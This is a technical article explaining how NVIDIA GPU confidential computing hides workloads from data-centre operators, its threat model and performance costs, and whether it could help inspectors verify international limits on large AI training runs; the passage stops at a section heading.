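# GPU confidential computing: what it hides from data-centre operators, and whether it could help verify AI treaties

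## Who can see inside a rented computer

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that let a customer run a program on somebody else's computer while preventing the computer's owner from reading the data or tampering with the program. Intel, AMD and Arm first built it into ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2023 NVIDIA extended it to the H100, a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Vendors sell it to banks, hospitals and AI companies as a privacy product. It also matters to AI governance, because a cloud company that can't read its customers' data can't easily tell whether a customer is training a very large AI model, and neither can its technicians or a government that questions them. The same chips also produce signed reports about how they are set up, which some researchers hope an inspector could use to check compliance with a treaty.

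### The parties

A *workload* is the program a customer runs, along with its data and any AI model it uses. On a shared server, each customer normally gets a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Party | Role | What it can read on an ordinary rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The customer whose workload runs on the machine | Its own workload |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the machines, including its administrators and technicians | Potentially everything in memory |
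| Host | The operator's own software on the machine, above all the *hypervisor*, which creates and manages the virtual machines | Everything in memory; this is the operator's way in |
| Chip vendor | Designs the processors and signs their firmware, the low-level software built into them | Nothing directly, though everyone else depends on its design |
| Outside inspector | A regulator or treaty body that wants to know what the machines are doing | Nothing, unless someone cooperates |

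One organisation can hold several of these roles. An AI developer that builds its own data centre is both tenant and operator, and confidential computing still applies there. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the reference document of the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry body, covers a company's own server room as well as the public cloud. There can also be more than one party on the tenant's side. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) separates the owner of an AI model from the owner of the data fed into it, and each wants to keep secrets from the other and from the company hosting the service.

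### What an administrator can read

The operator of an ordinary server can see nearly everything inside a virtual machine rented on it, because the hypervisor, the software that allocates memory to virtual machines, can also read that memory (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

Reading a rented machine's memory takes no hacking. Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core*, a page from an administration manual, describes a troubleshooting command that copies a virtual machine's memory into a file for later analysis. According to IBM's *The virsh dump command*, it works on a machine in normal use, which by default pauses during the copying and then resumes. The file includes whatever the tenant's program had in memory at that moment, such as patient records or a customer's question to a chatbot. A GPU has its own memory, which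 the hypervisor can also access on an unprotected machine.

Technicians can also get in through the management controller, a small second computer in most data-centre servers. It has its own network connection, so staff can repair or update a machine without walking up to it. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a technician who logs into it gets a virtual screen and keyboard for the main machine, power control, firmware updates, temperature readings, and an inventory of the GPUs with their performance counters. He calls the consequences "catastrophic" if the wrong person gains that access.

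Some operators have removed this access themselves. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that no person or system can log in to its current servers or read a customer's memory on them, and that even its most privileged staff are limited to a short list of logged maintenance commands. AWS also says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access. This is a competitor's description, but it matches the manuals above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such restrictions are hard to check from outside, but add that a third party reviewed the AWS design. Even a tenant who distrusts AWS therefore has to rely on its engineering or on the reviewer's report.

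### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Security engineers sort data into three states. Data *at rest* is stored on a disk, data *in transit* is moving across a network, and data *in use* is in the machine's memory while a program works on it. Encryption is routine and works well for data at rest and in transit, but it doesn't protect data in use, because a normal processor can only compute on decrypted data. The keys that unlock the disk usually have to be in memory as well, so someone who can copy the memory may also be able to decrypt the disk.

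*Homomorphic encryption* avoids this problem by letting a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. But it is very slow, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not yet mature enough for AI at today's scale. The Confidential Computing Consortium also notes that a typical homomorphic scheme keeps the data secret but can't show that the machine performed the right calculation. The practical alternative is to decrypt the data in a place the host can't reach.

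### The protected space

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's other software cannot read or alter what runs there. Typically the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that no software can obtain. The hypervisor still allocates that memory, but it can read only encrypted data from it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that gives some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, change that data, or change the code. Unauthorised parties can include other programs on the host, the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure, and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Some TEEs also keep the code secret, though the definition does not require it. Code secrecy matters a good deal here because an operator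 who could read a training program's code would have little need to see the data.

Intel's SGX, an early TEE from 2015, protected individual programs. Gloria Z notes that its memory limits were tight and that developers had to write software specially for it. The newer form of TEE is the *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), a whole virtual machine that the processor protects. Intel's technology for this is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Ordinary software runs in a CVM much as it would anywhere else, which is a large part of why cloud companies now sell them.

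Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that a CVM alone is of limited use for AI, because the prompts, the model and the intermediate results all pass through GPU memory. A GPU setting called *confidential mode* addresses this by closing the GPU's memory to the host and encrypting the traffic between the GPU and the CVM. The tenant then has one protected space spanning the CPU and GPU.

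NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes a table of what each party may access. The operator has no access to decrypted memory, model weights or keys, but everyone still relies on it to keep the service running. It can still switch the machine off, cut the network, or refuse to start the workload.

A tenant who rents a protected machine mostly has to trust the chip vendor instead of the operator. *Confidential computing*, a briefing by Attoresi for the European Union's data-protection supervisor, describes the hardware manufacturer as the original source of trust and concludes that the security of its supply chain becomes essential. The tenant must trust that NVIDIA and Intel or AMD built the machine properly and kept their signing keys safe. This is a reasonable risk for a hospital, but a government that suspects a foreign chip vendor of working with a foreign intelligence service may not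 accept it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make it uneconomic for the owner of a platform to get at the data. It concedes that no security is absolute and says that nation states may weigh the costs differently from other attackers. It leaves out of scope physical attacks that need long or invasive access to the chip. It also warns that the protection assumes there are no exploitable *side channels*, which are physical or timing effects, such as power use, that reveal something about a computation without access to its data. Commercial buyers can accept those exclusions because a cloud provider caught dismantling its customers' chips would lose its business, but that risk may not restrain a state in a dispute with another state.

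### Who wanted it, and why

Much of the demand for confidential computing came from privacy law. Nertney names the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the American statutes on health records and financial privacy as obstacles to using AI on sensitive data. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), in a companion paper on the technology's uses, says a data breach under the European regulation can cost a company up to 4% of its annual revenue. A firm facing such a penalty would want to be able to show that its cloud provider could not have seen the data.

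Some users want to combine data that it would be illegal or unwise to show each other. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of several hospitals training one model to detect brain tumours from their pooled scans, with each hospital's patient records hidden from the others. Financial firms could combine their data in the same way to detect fraud.

Owners of AI models have a different worry, which is that someone will steal their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that installs its model on a customer's or a cloud company's machines hands over the files containing those numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that OpenAI wants weights to stay encrypted until they load onto the GPU. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls theft of the weights by the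 infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. It also says that the infrastructure's owner has no assurance that a tenant's workload is benign. NVIDIA has in mind malicious code that tries to break out into the host, but the owner also has no assurance that a tenant isn't running a workload that is harmless to the server and forbidden by a treaty.

The technology is well past the laboratory stage. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of protected machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on Google's cloud and described how Apple runs part of its private AI service there. Lugani and Narjala work for Google and are selling the product, so their customers' enthusiasm deserves some skepticism, but the range of customers (finance, health care, government) is informative.

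### Training, inference and the problem of checking an agreement

*Training* is the process that produces a model. A developer starts with a neural network whose weights are more or less random. Computers then feed it data, measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes many thousands of GPUs and lasts weeks or months, and the unfinished weights stay in the machines' memory throughout.

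*Inference* is the use of a finished model. The computer loads the weights, takes in a question and calculates an answer without changing the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, so inference at that size also takes several GPUs working together. An operator can switch the same chips between training and inference.

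Proposals for international agreements on advanced AI often limit large training runs, because these runs create new capabilities and need a concentration of chips and electricity that few organisations have and none can easily hide. Once a run is finished, the resulting model is a file that is easy to copy. Gloria Z argues that no such agreement is viable without verification, because nations would be extremely tempted to cheat in secret, especially if they thought their rivals were already cheating. She wrote as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such an agreement, but she speaks for herself.

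People are one possible source of evidence. The staff who install the servers, replace failed GPUs, run the network and maintain the cooling might notice that a supposedly ordinary data centre has spent three months on a single job. On an unprotected machine, an administrator could also copy the memory and find the training program. Confidential mode is designed to prevent this, whatever the administrator's motive. The tenant's own researchers would still know what the program does, because they wrote it.

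Even developers might eventually see less of their own models. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant to withstand theft by state-backed hackers. For models dangerous enough to need those levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to seal the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the developer has no direct access to them. This is sensible advice for guarding against spies, but it would also leave fewer people who could tell an inspector, from direct knowledge, what a model contains.

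The signed reports might make up for some of this. Commercially, they let a tenant confirm that a remote machine is running the tenant's software, unaltered, before sending it any secrets. An inspector would be checking software that somebody else wrote on a machine that somebody else controls, and both might want to mislead the inspector. Gloria Z treats checking other people's software as a separate and harder problem, since proof that a program is running unaltered doesn't show whether the program is acceptable.

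What does GPU confidential computing stop a data-centre operator and its staff from learning about a large training run? And can an inspector who trusts neither the operator nor the tenant use the same hardware to verify anything about that run?

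## How a GPU hides a workload from the machine's operator

To run a protected job on an H100, the operator switches on confidential mode and resets the chip. The chip boots, checks its own firmware and blocks the host from its memory. The tenant's software then sets up an encrypted connection to the chip and starts the job. When the job ends, the chip wipes its memory before the next tenant can use it. NVIDIA has published an outline of this sequence but keeps most of the firmware secret, so the most detailed account comes from outsiders at IBM and Ohio State University.

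### Reconstructing a closed system

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how the GPU's confidential computing mode operates. They did not have NVIDIA's internal documents, and the company's overviews show the chip's security processors in diagrams but explain little about what each one does. Its patents give more detail, but in abstract legal language that could cover many different designs.

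The team traced calls to the chip by adding code to the *driver*, the software an operating system uses to control the GPU. They could do this because NVIDIA publishes part of the driver's source code. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for CUDA, its software for running programs on its GPUs, so the team replaced the libraries that CUDA relies on with modified versions and recorded which functions it called. They then compared their observations with the patents.

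Some of Gu and colleagues' findings are still inferences. NVIDIA engineers said in a conference talk that a processor called the Foundation Security Processor switches on confidential-computing mode and produces the chip's signed reports, but NVIDIA's patents describe a different processor, SEC2, doing both jobs. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2, but say the answer makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. Their test server had eight H100s, but its setup could not protect several GPUs together, so their measurements cover only a single GPU attached to a single CVM.

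### Why the CPU needs protection too

A GPU can't run a training job by itself. The CPU runs the operating system, loads the training data from disk, and sends the GPU both the data and the small programs that process it. The data and programs are in the confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) memory before they reach the GPU, so an operator who could copy that memory wouldn't need to get into the GPU. The same memory holds the driver and the keys that encrypt the driver's traffic with the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the CVM has effectively undermined the GPU's protection as well.

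NVIDIA therefore requires a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine, with either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends the newer AMD version, SEV-SNP, because it also guards against tampering with memory. On these CPUs, each confidential virtual machine (CVM) has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory modules and decrypts it as it is read back.

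Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that a TDX tenant has to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine and set up disk encryption separately. A flaw in the CPU's protection that exposes the CVM also exposes the GPU job. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on weaknesses in SEV-SNP and four on weaknesses in TDX, and they warn that such weaknesses need prompt firmware updates.

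The CPU's protection also blocks attached devices, including the GPU, from the CVM's private memory. The GPU can reach only the memory pages that the CVM has marked as shared, and the host can read those pages too. Much of confidential mode exists to move data safely through these shared pages.

### Switching the mode on

The operator controls whether confidential computing is on. According to NVIDIA, the host can send the command over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices, or through the server's management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a small attached memory chip and applies it at the next reset. The hypervisor can set each GPU separately, so protected and unprotected GPUs can run in the same server. A tenant therefore can't rely on the operator's description of the server, and should check the GPU's signed report before sending the GPU anything secret.

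When the chip resets, a lock blocks access to its memory until the firmware has wiped both the memory and the chip's internal state. Nertney explains that this guards against *cold-boot attacks*, in which somebody restarts a machine and reads what the previous program left behind. The firmware then sets up a firewall before enabling the PCIe link, so the host never has an open link to the chip without the firewall in place.

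The switch has three positions:

| Setting | Encryption and firewalls | Performance counters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Inactive | Available | Ordinary work |
| On | Active | Disabled | Confidential work |
| Developer tools | Active according to NVIDIA's white papers, disabled according to its developer blog | Available | Finding out why a program runs slowly in confidential mode |

*Performance counters* are circuits that measure what the GPU is doing while it runs a program. Programmers use them to find slow parts of their code. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an outsider could use the same readings to infer how the GPU is behaving, which would make the counters a side channel, so confidential mode turns them off. This also removes a tool that would have been useful to an inspector.

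NVIDIA has described the developer setting in two incompatible ways. Its blog post on the H100 says the setting imitates confidential mode with the security protections disabled. Nertney's white paper and its 2025 successor say encryption stays on and only access to the counters changes. The white papers are more specific and probably right, but a tenant with real secrets should avoid the setting either way, since the counters alone might reveal something.

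Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips, and limits the management controller to what Nertney calls anonymous "card health" information about the GPU. Technicians can no longer read performance counters remotely and can see little more than whether the card is working.

### Booting through signature checks

An operator who can't read the GPU's memory directly might try to install altered firmware that leaks its contents. The H100 prevents this by running only firmware that carries NVIDIA's digital signature. Each component checks the next one before it starts, beginning with code that nobody can change after manufacture.

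Gu and colleagues take the order of these checks from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. On boards with a separate security chip, the chain starts with that chip. The Foundation Security Processor is next, and both the separate chip and the processor's own permanent boot code check its firmware. The chain continues to the GPU System Processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources, and then to SEC2.

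NVIDIA ships the System Processor's firmware with the driver, which runs inside the CVM, so this part of the boot has to wait until the CVM has started. The driver places two pieces of firmware, a small loader and a much larger main program, in memory that the host can read and change. It then gives the Foundation Security Processor the loader's location and the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader into the GPU and verifies its signature. The loader then runs, copies the main program into the GPU's memory and verifies that too.

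The host can corrupt either piece while it is in the unprotected memory, but then the signature won't match and the boot will fail. So the operator can stop the GPU from starting but can't make it start with different firmware.

A valid signature proves only that NVIDIA issued the firmware. An old version with a known security hole has a valid signature too, so the tenant also needs to know which version the GPU has loaded.

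### Agreeing on keys in front of the operator

The driver and the GPU now need a shared encryption key, but they can only communicate through a machine that the operator controls. They agree on a key using a *Diffie-Hellman key exchange*, a standard technique from the 1970s. In its textbook form, both sides start with the same two public numbers, a base g and a large prime p. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get gᵃᵇ mod p. The operator can read both messages, but if the numbers are large enough, no known method can recover a or b from them in a practical amount of time.

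The operator could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, running a separate exchange with each. To rule this out, the GPU proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory.

The shared secret is then used to derive a set of keys, of which Gu and colleagues list 44. Six protect traffic with the System Processor, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the *copy engines*, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. The H100 presents eight copy engines to software, and each has four keys because each direction uses separate keys for the operating system and ordinary applications.

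The H100 encrypts data with AES-GCM, a widely used standard, using 256-bit keys. The sender combines the key with a 96-bit number called an *initialisation vector*, which changes with every message. If it didn't change, the same data sent twice would produce the same ciphertext, and the operator could spot the repetition. AES-GCM also produces a tag, a value that only somebody with the key can calculate from the message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ, so the operator can't alter data on the way without causing an error.

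Replaying an old message doesn't work either. Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it to set the initialisation vector. By the time the operator resends a recorded message, the receiver's count has increased and the tag no longer matches. One key has enough initialisation vectors for 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically.

### What the firewall hides

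On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and its *registers*, the small storage locations that hold the chip's settings and status. They do this through windows that the GPU opens in the computer's address space. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most of the registers and blocks the host from the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

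NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of which registers stay visible in confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues tested this themselves. They wrote a program that reads the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100, as a curious administrator might. It reads four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

With confidential computing mode off, 7.94% of the host's reads, or about 333,000 fields, returned a nonzero value, 80.25% returned an error code, and the rest returned zero. With the mode on, only 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, returned a nonzero value, while 0.19% returned an error code and 99.78% returned zero.

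This is good evidence, from researchers outside NVIDIA, that the firewall works. But the scan only counts fields and doesn't show what they mean, and the operator could learn more from one remaining register than from thousands of the hidden ones. The count of 1,042 is also a minimum, because the scan can't distinguish a visible register containing zero from a hidden one. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why the operator needs them.

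The GPU also has barriers that keep the tenant's data in. Once one of its computing circuits has accessed the protected region, any attempt by that circuit to use unprotected memory causes a fault. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt whatever leaves. So a bug in the tenant's GPU program shouldn't be able to write an unencrypted model to memory that the host can read.

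### Getting the data across

Once the tenant has checked the GPU's report and marked the chip as ready, the job can start. Suppose the program has a batch of training data to send to the GPU.

1. The driver software in the CVM encrypts the batch in the CVM's private memory.
2. It copies the ciphertext to a *staging buffer*, an area of shared memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read.
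3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link, checks the tag, and decrypts the batch into the protected region.

Results return by the same route. The operator can copy the staging buffer at any time, or attach a device to the PCIe link and record all its traffic, but will collect only ciphertext. Eavesdropping is a realistic threat. Gu and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2021 in which neural networks were reconstructed from unprotected memory and PCIe traffic.

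NVIDIA says the driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs it sends to the GPU. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the driver encrypts the contents of many internal messages, but found that some of the control data around those messages was unencrypted.

Training data, model weights and GPU programs are what a tenant most wants to hide, but the researchers could not confirm how they are protected. All three travel through CUDA, whose code NVIDIA keeps closed. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the appropriate keys and call an encryption library, which fits NVIDIA's description. But they call their account of how CUDA protects this material "reasoned speculation", and their results table puts a question mark against it. The public evidence therefore consists of NVIDIA's description and some indirect observation. There is no particular reason to think that NVIDIA is wrong, but an inspector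 or a suspicious government would probably want somebody to test its description.

### Why the GPU computes on plaintext

Training a model consists largely of multiplying weights by data and adding up the results, and a GPU can't do this on data under ordinary encryption because multiplying the encrypted numbers produces nonsense. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but Chrapek and colleagues estimate that it makes computation up to 10,000 times slower and data up to 10,000 times larger, with even simple image-recognition models taking minutes to produce an answer. The H100 therefore decrypts everything on arrival and computes at full speed, so encryption slows only the transfers in and out.

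The arithmetic circuits' need for plaintext doesn't explain why the GPU's memory holds plaintext too. Intel and AMD CPUs also compute on plaintext, but they encrypt data whenever it goes out to memory. They do this because their memory modules plug into the motherboard, where a technician can reach the wires. The H100's memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and NVIDIA says that it "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted".

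NVIDIA's white papers are slightly ambiguous about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Nertney's paper mentions private keys "used to encrypt/decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which seems to imply that it is, and the 2025 edition repeats the claim in nearly the same words. NVIDIA's explicit statement that the H100's memory is not encrypted deserves more weight, because NVIDIA makes it while explaining why confidential mode doesn't slow that memory down, and Gu and colleagues also describe the data in GPU memory as plaintext. The white papers may only mean the keys that protect data on its way to and from that memory. The 2025 edition also covers Blackwell, the generation after the H100, but doesn't state explicitly whether Blackwell's memory is encrypted.

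An H100 holds the tenant's weights unencrypted, inside the operator's building, throughout the job. The firewall blocks the host's software from accessing them, and the chip's packaging makes them hard, but not impossible, to reach with a probe.

### Wiping the memory

The GPU wipes some memory while the job is still running. When the tenant's program frees a piece of memory, the driver sends SEC2 a command to overwrite it with zeros, splitting large areas into chunks. The driver signs these commands and SEC2 verifies the signatures, so the host can't alter a command to skip part of the memory.

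When the job ends, the host resets the GPU. SEC2 deletes the session keys, and the chip wipes its memory before the host can access it again. The key that protected the CVM's memory disappears when the CVM shuts down.

An operator who gets suspicious halfway through a training run can stop the job at any time, but can't keep a readable copy of what was running. The reset that would reopen the GPU's memory to the host also erases that memory. A copy of the CVM's memory would be ciphertext, and the key would be gone. Only what the tenant had saved to disk would be left, and a careful tenant would have encrypted that too, so anyone who wanted to preserve evidence would need the tenant's cooperation.

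### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA opened confidential mode on the H100, part of its Hopper generation, to early users in July 2023. The later general release supported only CVMs with a single GPU. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between its chips.

For servers with eight H100s or H200s (a later Hopper model), NVIDIA added a variant called *Protected PCIe*, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single CVM. It still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA says it removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who can intercept traffic on those links or at the switches might be able to read the data or tamper with it. In a training run, that traffic would include the intermediate results that GPUs must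 share to train one model together.

NVIDIA has been slow to update its documents. In 2023, Nertney named NVLink alongside PCIe as a connection that an attacker might tap, and wrote that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The 2025 edition keeps the statement about encryption, even though a few pages earlier it says that NVLink traffic in Protected PCIe is unencrypted. A tenant who read only the general description would wrongly conclude that an eight-GPU Hopper server encrypts the traffic between its GPUs.

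Blackwell closes this gap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that the company's eight-GPU Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic and support confidential computing across all eight GPUs.

Blackwell can also, in principle, work without the staging buffer. A newer set of standards lets the CPU admit a verified GPU into the CVM's protected space, so that the GPU can read the CVM's private memory directly while hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link. This should be faster, and also safer because the hardware encrypts everything that crosses the link. The current method relies on NVIDIA's programmers to encrypt each kind of data separately, and Gu and colleagues found that they had missed some.

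This feature has been slow to arrive. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an available alternative and in another as a future one. Gu and colleagues checked the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver and found that Blackwell, like Hopper, still supported only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow. A tenant can use the feature only if the CPU, the GPU, the firmware and any PCIe switch between the two chips all support it.

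The next generation, Rubin, extends the protection from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one cabinet, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and VentureBeat both report that it encrypts data in transit on every bus, including all of the NVLink connections. A system can encrypt every connection and still hold plaintext in its memory, as the H100 does.

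The Rubin rack also uses NVIDIA's own CPU, Vera, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's previous CPU, Grace, did not, so a machine built around it lacked the protected CPU that confidential mode needs. With Vera and Rubin, the tenant relies on NVIDIA to protect both the CPU and the GPU, whereas on a Hopper server the CPU is designed by Intel or AMD.

| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
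|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer, with direct access planned | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not applicable | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Protected CPU | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA |

The evidence behind this table gets weaker from left to right. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single H100. The Blackwell column is based mainly on NVIDIA's own documents, and the Rubin column on NVIDIA's announcement and press reports of it.

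### Which attackers the mode is meant to stop

A system's *threat model* is the list of attacks it should withstand. NVIDIA's covers software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic" physical attacks, meaning devices attached to the PCIe link or the CPU's memory connections to record the data passing through. It also covers replayed messages and *rollback* attacks, in which the operator restores an older version of the software or data.

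Gu and colleagues assume that the operator may be an attacker who controls the host's operating system, its hypervisor, the firmware that starts the machine and every device plugged into it. The attacker may also read and alter traffic to the GPU, log in through the management controller, install different GPU firmware, move a GPU from one CVM to another, or pull it out of the server. These abilities cover almost everything a data-centre administrator or technician does with ordinary tools. If the mode works as NVIDIA describes, neither can read the tenant's data or code.

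The threat model leaves out denial of service, so the operator can still cut a job off or refuse to run it. This is useful for governance because an operator could obey a legal order to stop a workload without being able to see what the workload was. A commercial tenant, however, would call it a weakness.

It also leaves out "sophisticated" physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the connections or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider these technically challenging, with a high chance of destroying the chip, but a successful attack on an H100 would expose plaintext. NVIDIA's blog post on the H100 lists "physical attacks" among the threats that the mode protects against, without the word "basic", which is a broader claim than either of the company's white papers makes.

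## Whether a large training run fits inside the protection

OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Oracle's cloud, according to an NVIDIA announcement summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). The benchmarks of confidential mode described below cover at most eight GPUs. Within one server, the slowdown looks tolerable, even for training. Traffic between servers is a bigger problem, because confidential mode blocks the usual fast route and there seem to be no published measurements of the slower alternative.

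### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced nearly all the time lost in confidential mode to communication. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and then off, on one server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low overhead, but they also published some unflattering numbers.

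Some of the time goes on launching work on the GPU, because the CPU starts each small program with a separate command. In confidential mode, the command has to pass through an encrypted channel, which raised the launch time from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. A language model generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step can need nearly 200 commands. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, about 50% longer.

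Large batches slow down less because this delay is roughly fixed. The GPU was answering eight requests at once in that test. If it had enough requests for each step to take 15 milliseconds, the same extra 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%. Programmers can also record the sequence of commands and launch it as one unit, which reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test.

Copying data between the CPU and the GPU is also much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted path in one test and 3.5 in another, against 51.6 without encryption. Only about one CPU core at a time encrypts each GPU's traffic, so adding cores doesn't help. The slower copying matters little once a model's weights are in GPU memory, but it matters a lot if a program keeps moving them in and out.

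Confidential mode can also leave the GPU idle. Normally, the GPU starts its next step while the last result is still being copied to the CPU, but in confidential mode it may have to wait for the copy to finish. With an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for running language models, an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput fell by 34–39%. A patched version reduced the typical loss to about 1% with a 72-billion-parameter model, although the worst case was 6.5%. Overhead figures for confidential mode should therefore be reported with the software they were measured on.

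### Inference: usually a few percent

Asad and Grunseid estimate that confidential computing slows inference by 1–3% on a well-configured Blackwell server. Their main test used a 229-billion-parameter model, which lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The loss was larger for short answers, at about 14% when the model wrote only 256 tokens. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference speed on Blackwell, a best case that is consistent with these results.

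The older Hopper results are similar. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on a single H100 and a single H200. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, lost 6.9% of its speed on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable loss on the H100. But it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, about 27 times fewer than a model one-fifth its size, and a fixed delay makes little difference to a job that slow. Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

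The slowdown is much larger when a GPU repeatedly loads different models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, loading each one when requests for it came in. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so the protection reduced normal throughput by roughly 31–41%. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting the weights each time they were loaded. A training run keeps its weights on the GPUs, so this result is a poor guide to training.

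### Training: one server and three tests

Training has hardly been measured. Of these studies, only Asad and Grunseid's includes it, and they tested three setups on their single eight-GPU server.

They first trained a 41-billion-parameter model by splitting every layer across the eight GPUs, which then had to combine their partial results at each layer. Protection lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or by 13%. The second model, with about 43 billion parameters, was a *mixture of experts*, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens and the GPUs constantly send tokens to one another. Protection lengthened its steps from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, or by 11%.

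The third test repeated the first with 8-bit arithmetic, and the slowdown rose to 24%. Asad and Grunseid leave this result out of their headline range of 10–13%. There is some reason to discount it. 8-bit arithmetic should make training faster, but here training was slower even with the protection off, so the setup may have been badly tuned.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training overhead to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. When all the GPUs pooled their results, the links carried 156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without. They report this as a 10% loss, but their figures give nearly 16%. Larger batches reduce the share of time lost to launch delays but not the share lost to encryption, because they also send more data over the links.

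| Study | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Inference, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 0–9% of throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% of throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with constant model swapping | About 31–41% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software | Inference, 8 billion parameters | 34–39% of throughput |
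| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | Inference, 229 billion parameters | About 3% of throughput, or 14% with short answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 41 to 43 billion parameters | Steps 11–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |

### From one GPU to a rack

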